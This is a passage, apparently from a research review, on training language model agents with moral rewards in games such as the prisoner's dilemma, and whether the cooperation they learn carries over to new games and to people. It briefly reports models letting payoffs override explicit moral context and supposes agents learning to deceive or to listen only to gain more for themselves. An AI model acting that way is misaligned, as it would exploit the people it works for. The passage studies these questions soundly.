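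The other rule comes from utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone. It rewards the model for the two players' combined points. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, the rewards would be:

| Outcome | Model's own points | Combined points |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Only the model defects | 5 | 5 |
| Only the partner defects | 0 | 5 |
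| Both defect | 1 | 2 |

A utilitarian model gains by cooperating whatever its partner does. Its reward is 6 rather than 5 if the partner cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the partner defects. When Tennant and colleagues first trained a model to maximise its own points and then switched to a moral reward, the model could unlearn its selfish strategy.

They then tested the trained models on four other two-player, two-action games. Some of the moral strategies carried over, which shows that a model can apply a rule it learned in one game to another with different payoffs.

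The utilitarian model generalised poorly, cooperating in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, "maximise the combined points" and "always cooperate" recommend the same move in every round, so the training could not teach the model the difference. The two rules can recommend different moves in other games. If two cooperators earned 1 point each and two defectors earned 4 each, a utilitarian who expected the partner to defect should defect as well, but a model that had learned only to cooperate would still cooperate.

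The models had also learned something about the arbitrary labels given to the moves in training. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the one for cooperating meant defecting, the models' behaviour changed. A model that had fully learned the rule would have switched labels and made the same moves as before.

This study used the same agent throughout and compared versions trained on different rewards. But every test was another small game with stated payoffs and no human partners, so the results concern only transfer between games.

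*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a different way of teaching a moral preference. The researchers used economic formulas to generate examples of play in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate them. One set of examples came from a purely selfish player. The other came from a player economists call *homo moralis*, who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In its simplest form, this player maximises

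(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × payoff if both players made the same choice,

where κ is the moral weight, between 0 and 1. Suppose the partner is certain to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma above. Cooperating is worth 3, and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. Cooperation is better when κ is above one half. If the partner is certain to defect, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so a κ above one third is enough.

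Unlike the weighted sum in the A/B game, this objective is not other-regarding, because its formula doesn't include the partner's payoff. It does offer a good way to meet the fourth condition. The selfish and moral versions start from the same model and learn from the same game, so if they treated people differently in an unrelated task, the likely reason would be the preference each had learned.

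### General skill or the game's incentives

The case for training on games is that many of them require the same abilities, such as working out what others want, remembering what they promised and repairing a relationship after a quarrel. A trick that works in one game often fails in another, so a model that trains on enough different games should come to rely on whatever helps in all of them.

Guertler, Cheng and colleagues built *TextArena* (2025), a collection of more than 57 text games for training and testing language models, including online play against people. They argue that standard tests rarely cover social skills such as negotiation, deception and working out what others think. Social skills are not always cooperative, since a model that learns to deceive people has also learned something about them.

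*GIFT* (2026), which uses games to train general abilities, cites earlier work in which self-play and repeated interaction improved models' reasoning, alignment and ability to adapt their strategy. It also criticises that work for using too few kinds of game and for paying too little attention to the results of training on several tasks at once. The strongest evidence from studies with people still comes from tests within games. Agents that had trained in many Overcooked kitchens worked well with people in new ones, and GPT-3.5 bargained better with people after self-play.

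Sceptics can reply that training teaches an agent whatever raises its reward, so learning to cooperate in a game that rewards cooperation is little evidence of what the agent will do when helping someone is against its own interests. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games set in morally charged situations. The models often failed to act on the moral context even when it was explicit, particularly if doing so would lower their payoff.

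This result shows that payoffs can override a model's moral judgement, but the study did not test what models learn from training on games. Tennant and colleagues' experiment is more directly relevant to the sceptics' argument. Its utilitarian model learned a habit that happened to suit the training game, and the models partly tied what they learned to arbitrary labels.

Higher scores can also come from skills that have nothing to do with other people. Guertler and colleagues note that results in their games depend partly on how well a model understands the rules and the format. They also report that some reasoning models revealed their cards or secret roles during play. A model that stops revealing them will win more often without understanding its opponents any better. Much of GPT-3.5's improvement in bargaining also came from skills unrelated to other people.

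Varied training might overcome some of these problems. If the labels change from game to game, and cooperating sometimes helps nobody, a fixed habit of cooperation will no longer earn the highest reward. The model would have to consider how each choice affects the other player. Researchers could then test both the trained model and the same model without this training on the holiday shifts, and ask the colleagues afterwards whether the schedule was fair.

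Even then, a model could learn a general skill and still use it selfishly. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to listen carefully so that it could claim more for itself, and an agent could learn to do the same from a game that rewards only its own points. In the shift experiment, such an agent might do well as a neutral helper because it would have nothing to gain. A harder test would give the agent a stake, for example by having it negotiate for one colleague while the other relies on what it says.
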